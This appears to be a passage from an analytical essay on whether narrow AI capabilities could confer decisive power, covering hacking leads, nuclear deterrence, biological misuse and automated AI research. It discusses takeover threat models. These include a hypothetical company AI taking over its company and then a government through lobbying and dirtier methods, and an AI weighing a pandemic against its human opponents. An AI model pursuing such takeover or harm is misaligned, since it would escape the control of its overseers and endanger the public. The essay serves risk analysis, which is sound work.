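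Some preparation of this kind is under way. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and instead gave software vendors access through Project Glasswing (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*). The model reportedly helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox alone (WiredGov, *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, 2026).

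How long such a head start lasts depends partly on how quickly open-weight models catch up, since anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The institute warned that this gap does not predict how quickly open-weight models will match the larger jumps since April 2026.

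A gap of a few months may not give defenders enough time to update old systems. It also makes it hard to turn exclusive hacking ability into lasting control, because rivals would soon have the same ability.

His argument is weakest if one organisation gets far ahead of its competitors. He accepts that this could happen through automated AI research, using tools that the organisation keeps to itself. The defences would then have to withstand an attacker several generations ahead, and the organisation best able to prepare them might also be the one that others need protection from.

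### Why a few surviving submarines matter

A nuclear-armed state can lose most of a war and still refuse to surrender. It has a secure second strike if, after an attack, it would still have enough weapons to retaliate and leaders able to give the order. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* explains that a state has a stronger incentive to strike first if it thinks its opponent lacks this ability.

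In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (2025), Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that whether AI could make one country dominant depends mainly on whether it can undermine nuclear deterrence. They expect AI's ability to confer dominance to remain limited as long as rivals keep a secure second strike. If AI did undermine deterrence, they think it could give one state an unrivalled ability to threaten and coerce others.

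A disarming attack has to destroy nearly all of a country's nuclear weapons, because a single missile submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. Suppose a country has ten such submarines at sea, and an attacker has an independent 90% chance of destroying each one. The attacker then has only about a 35% chance of destroying all ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). With a 99% chance per submarine, the chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90%. To be 99% sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.9% for each.

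The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose instead that the attacker relies on a single new sensing method, which has a 90% chance of exposing every submarine and otherwise exposes none. Each submarine is still 90% likely to be destroyed, but the chance of destroying all ten rises from 35% to 90%. The attacker could reduce the uncertainty by quietly tracking submarines in peacetime, but it would be much harder to rehearse destroying them all before any could launch.

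Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in "The New Era of Counterforce" (2017) that nuclear arsenals were becoming more vulnerable even without advanced AI. More accurate missiles had weakened the protection of concrete silos, and better sensors were making mobile weapons easier to find. They estimated that the chance of a US submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9% in 1985 to 80% in 2017. "An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence" (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could also undermine deterrence.

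The silo figures are strong evidence about targets whose location is known, but submarines depend on staying hidden. Better analysis of sensor data could help to find them, but the attacker would also need sensors across large areas of ocean and weapons close enough to strike in time. Those sensors and weapons take years to build, and rivals could respond with decoys, quieter submarines or more mobile missiles on land. Winter-Levy and Lalwani's doubts therefore seem better founded for the near future. Still, submarine detection is perhaps the clearest example of how a narrow ability could become decisive, since the AI would need no skill at conversation, politics or science in general.

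An attempt to gain this advantage could be dangerous even if it failed. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear-armed states that are less confident in their second strike are more likely to integrate AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed. A country might take that risk merely because it feared losing its submarines.

Rivals might also act before the advantage exists. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to use cyberattacks or, if those fail, strikes on data centres to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country dominance. They call this deterrent "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", and it depends on rivals recognising the threat in time. A huge data centre is difficult to hide, but a specialised program for analysing sonar data might be easier to conceal, so the deterrent may work better against attempts to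 build general superintelligence than against a narrow military breakthrough.

### Wider access and worse weapons

In a 2023 paper on AI and biological misuse, the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink distinguished two dangers. Language models could increase the number of people able to cause harm by explaining difficult work to those without specialist training. Biological design tools, which are models trained on data such as genetic sequences and protein structures, could help experts create biological agents more harmful than any found in nature. Safeguards on chatbots do little to prevent misuse of the design tools, many of which researchers publish openly.

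The evidence on whether language models could help people make biological weapons varies with what researchers measure. In the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. In Anthropic's own trial, people who used Opus 4 to write plans scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

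*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of practical laboratory tasks. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference well within chance. The models did seem to help with some individual tasks. So few people finished the core sequence that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models it tested are now more than a year old.

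Design tools have also advanced. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working virus genomes generated by AI. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and the team had excluded viruses that infect humans from the model's training data. Only 16 of roughly 300 designs worked. The work also relied on experts to choose a small, well-understood virus as the template and test the candidates in a laboratory, so it is still far from a tool that can design a pandemic virus on request.

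Companies that make DNA to order can block dangerous orders by comparing them with known threats. A Microsoft-led team reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The researchers warned the suppliers before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97% of the designs judged most likely to work. As with PHP, defenders found the weakness and distributed a fix first, but the fix works only at companies that screen their orders and install it.

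On this evidence, wider access was the first of Sandbrink's dangers to become a practical concern. By mid-2025 it had led two leading companies to change how they released their language models. The trial with novices suggests that those models had not yet removed the need for laboratory skill. AI-designed genomes show that design tools could eventually make the worst possible harm more severe, but not that they have done so. Sandbrink's distinction may also weaken as general models learn to operate specialised tools for their users.

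### The power to destroy and the power to rule

A group that could start a pandemic would be extremely dangerous, but that ability would not give it control over anything. A contagious disease would also threaten the group's own members and supporters. The group might try blackmail, but it would have to convince governments that it was able and willing to release the disease, and then keep them obeying while they searched for the group and developed vaccines. After an attack, it could no longer bargain by offering not to release the disease.

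Nuclear history also suggests that a country cannot rule others with weapons alone. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building its own bomb. The comparison is imperfect because the American arsenal was small at first. But collecting taxes, guarding borders, detecting resistance and keeping factories running all require people or machines, which weapons can support but not replace.

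A pandemic could weaken an AI's human opponents without harming the AI directly. But unless robots could take over, the AI would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips, so killing those people too early would endanger it as well.

An attack can still determine the future without putting anyone in charge. A catastrophe that killed most people or destroyed the institutions able to regulate AI could bring about Kokotajlo's point of no return, even if the attacker died too. An AI or its user could cause such a catastrophe without having the skills to govern afterwards.

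## Automating AI research

An AI that excels at hacking, persuasion or weapons design gives its owner one kind of power. Many people think an AI that excels at AI research is different, because an organisation could use it to build better AI for any of these purposes. The organisation could also use it to build a better AI researcher, which would speed up the next round of improvements.

AI is also better suited to AI research than to most other science. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, many experiments give results within days, and a company can run thousands of copies of a good model. But better software cannot replace physical equipment, such as the sensors needed to find submarines.

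### PASTA and AI services

Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), called a broader version of this ability PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". PASTA is AI, either one system or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky thought it could be transformative by itself, so he tried to forecast its arrival instead of AGI's. The number of people who can do science limits progress and grows slowly, whereas companies can copy software as often as their computers allow. That argument depends little on whether the software resembles a human mind or can do every other job. He put the chance that something close enough to PASTA would exist at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

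PASTA is still a demanding standard, because much of science involves laboratories, field trials and equipment. AI could take over AI research well before it can run a chemistry laboratory, and then help develop the missing abilities. The definition doesn't specify how much faster science must become, so two forecasters could agree about what AI will do and still give different dates for PASTA.

In 2019 Drexler described a way to automate research without building a general agent. In his model, Comprehensive AI Services, developers build many systems that each perform a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a component. AI research also consists of such tasks, so AI services gradually take over the work of developing new services. Eventually the collection can produce services that perform almost any task at a superhuman level. The collection as a whole is then generally intelligent,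 although no single system needs to be, and no system has to rewrite itself. People could set goals and monitor safety without taking part in the fastest steps of the research.

If he was right, AI could improve itself very quickly without having aims of its own. The people directing the services would control the results, at least until somebody used those services to build an agent.

Developers train foundation models once on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had instead given the impression that developers would train a separate model for each task. He illustrated the difference with invented prices. If each task costs $1 trillion to automate separately, 100 tasks cost $100 trillion, and companies automate them slowly. If a general model costs $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still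 costs $1 trillion, but all 100 cost only about $1.1 trillion. Companies would then quickly go from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

Barnett still expected some specialisation, because small models are cheaper to run. He also expected the cost of training to leave only a few companies at the frontier. Foundation models therefore make it less likely that AI gains one skill long before the others, but more likely that a few organisations control all of these skills.

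When Drexler revisited his report in 2023, he accepted that language models were unlike anything he had anticipated and that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. But he maintained that his account of how people develop and use AI still held, because companies adapt general models to particular jobs and general ability makes that specialisation easier. This argument supports his account of how people organise AI, but it does not restore the expectation that narrow abilities will arrive one at a time.

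### Limits of partial automation

AI can speed up research without doing all of it, but the part people still do limits the speedup. Suppose AI does 90% of the work 20 times faster than people did, and people do the remaining 10% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 4.5 days of AI work and 10 days of human work, or 14.5 days in total, which is 6.9 times faster. Even if the AI's share took no time, the human share would still take 10 days, so the project could not be more than 10 times faster.

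| Share of the work AI does | Overall speed if AI is 20 times faster | Limit, however fast AI becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration in AI research comes from automating the last few tasks. Those are likely to be the hardest for AI, so a very large speed-up may not happen until AI can do almost everything a researcher does.

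Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, applies the same reasoning to programming. If everyone used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double useful output. A team that can produce code more easily can test many more ideas, but its ideas will not necessarily be better. The number of lines of code that AI writes is therefore a poor measure of how much faster research has become.

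The limit is less strict if a machine can make up for a human skill it lacks in some other way. An AI with poor judgement about which ideas are promising might try all of them. But that requires computing power, and a company that already uses all its chips cannot run ten times as many experiments just because it has ten times as many researchers.

### From faster research to a decisive lead

A speed-up does not decide who wins if competitors speed up too. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project might still get far enough ahead. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets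 of 1850 obsolete within about ten years, and he guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have defeated the whole world of 1910. At 10 to 100 times that pace, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough.

Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo thought that the leading project could keep its lead without out-innovating the rest of the world combined, because it could hoard, using everything that others publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying would, and noted that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project but still built its first bomb four years after the Americans. He thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world in such a gradual takeoff.

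*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains a mistake Kokotajlo later found in the central step of his argument: he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 300 ideas that its rivals lack, and the rivals gain 100 ideas a year, they need three years to catch up. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas give a lead of only 0.3 years. By Kokotajlo's own rule, the company needs a lead of three years at that pace, which would take 3,000 hoarded ideas, ten times as many as it has.

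A project that discovers everything for itself can keep its lead in time as progress accelerates. Similarly, when a car joins a motorway three seconds ahead of an identical one, the distance between them grows as both accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Real companies get most of their ideas from public research, which speeds up their competitors too. If only 10% of the leader's new ideas are its own, its lead in time becomes much shorter. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a lead is hard to keep in a takeoff spread over many projects.

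He still thought it possible that a single company might produce about 30% of the strategically relevant progress at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. He thought this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage, but gave no calculation. A simple calculation suggests that the answer depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the company's 30% stays secret and everyone else shares the other 70%. The company's lead then grows by 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 years, every year. Starting with no lead, it would need seven years to build the 3-year lead required when progress is 10 times as fast as in the industrial era. At 100 times the industrial pace, it would need a lead of only 0.3 years, which would take a little over eight months to build. A company whose secret ideas improved its research would get there sooner, and leaks would slow it down.

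Kokotajlo's other remaining possibility was that a company might gain control of a government from within. Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that he was imagining a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and perhaps dirtier methods, rather than going to war with it. This would usually happen after the company's own AI had taken over the company. Such a takeover would give the company the resources of a state without requiring a technological lead over the whole world. It depends on AI being able to influence particular leaders, for which the evidence is still thin.

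Present-day leads look small under Kokotajlo's original rule. Closed models lead open-weight ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, which would be decisive only if progress were roughly 50 to 90 times as fast as in the industrial era and the lead did not shrink as progress sped up.

### Evidence on the speed of AI research

METR's best-known measurements concern the skills that AI research requires. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates each public model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It doubles about every 3.6 months.

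A 27-hour time horizon does not mean that a model can do any 27-hour job. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and the times are for people who are new to a project. A reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human working time are systematically off.

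Models do worse when a task calls for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programming problems because a computer can check the answers, but they may not know for months whether a new research direction was a good choice.

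Time horizons inside companies appear to be much shorter than METR's chart implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google on their own research work with estimates extrapolated from that chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Because everyday research is messier than a benchmark, this gap is a good reason not to predict research speedups directly from time horizons.

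METR also studied the speed of research at Anthropic, examining internal data over about 11 weeks and interviewing staff (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide uncertainty range for this estimate, from about 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and found no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing.

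Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The evidence for the speed-up comes partly from an internal version of a public capability index, but most of the evidence for attributing the speed-up to AI is secret.

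If AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more computing power for training. If algorithms used to account for half of all progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes researchers and experiments, which matter equally in Cotra's simple model, so the speed of discovery rises with the square root of research labour. Tripling that speed without more computing power for experiments takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally estimated 12 times.

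Such figures imply that AI already does nearly all of the work. If researchers still do whatever AI cannot, a tenfold gain in labour requires AI to do at least 90% of what they used to do. That share seems high given that public models cannot design a useful evaluation, although Anthropic's staff were using stronger internal models.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026). The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

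A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains ("Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases", The News International, November 2026). His statement may still be consistent with the index, which tracks how fast capability rises, because he was talking about where the gains come from. AI could be doing a large part of the work and only making up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The disagreement with METR may also be smaller than it looks, since a speed-up of 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, would be hard to distinguish from a steady trend.

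The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, expects much more acceleration soon. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026), all the authors consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before this update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. These forecasts rest mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, so they should not count as separate confirmation of that speed-up.

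Even full automation might not lead to runaway progress. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips. The METR assessment made him much more confident that automation is close, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. A doubling of speed counts against the view that limited computing power already holds research back severely, but it could still do so later, once researchers are so productive that they spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

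### The gap before general AI

Research skill is narrow under the definition used here if an AI can replace the best AI researchers while remaining much worse than people at diplomacy, management or physical work. But it is a much broader skill than finding software flaws or tracking submarines. Researchers write programs, design experiments, interpret ambiguous results and decide what is worth trying, and the last two require judgement that many other professions also need. An AI that acquired this judgement would probably already be close to general ability, which would fit Yudkowsky's view that skills generalise.

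Partial automation can therefore begin long before general AI, but the work people still do limits the speed-up. In May, METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before it was fully automated, and the company's later progress made that criticism look justified. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

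The AI Futures Project's forecasts imply a short gap between full automation of AI research and general AI. The project expects AI to be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happen on that schedule, the gap will be less than a year. Cotra's simplest extrapolation also reaches superintelligence within a year, but the computing limits that Davidson describes could lengthen the gap. DeepMind's figures give no date for either milestone, and are compatible with several more years in which AI does much of the research under human direction.
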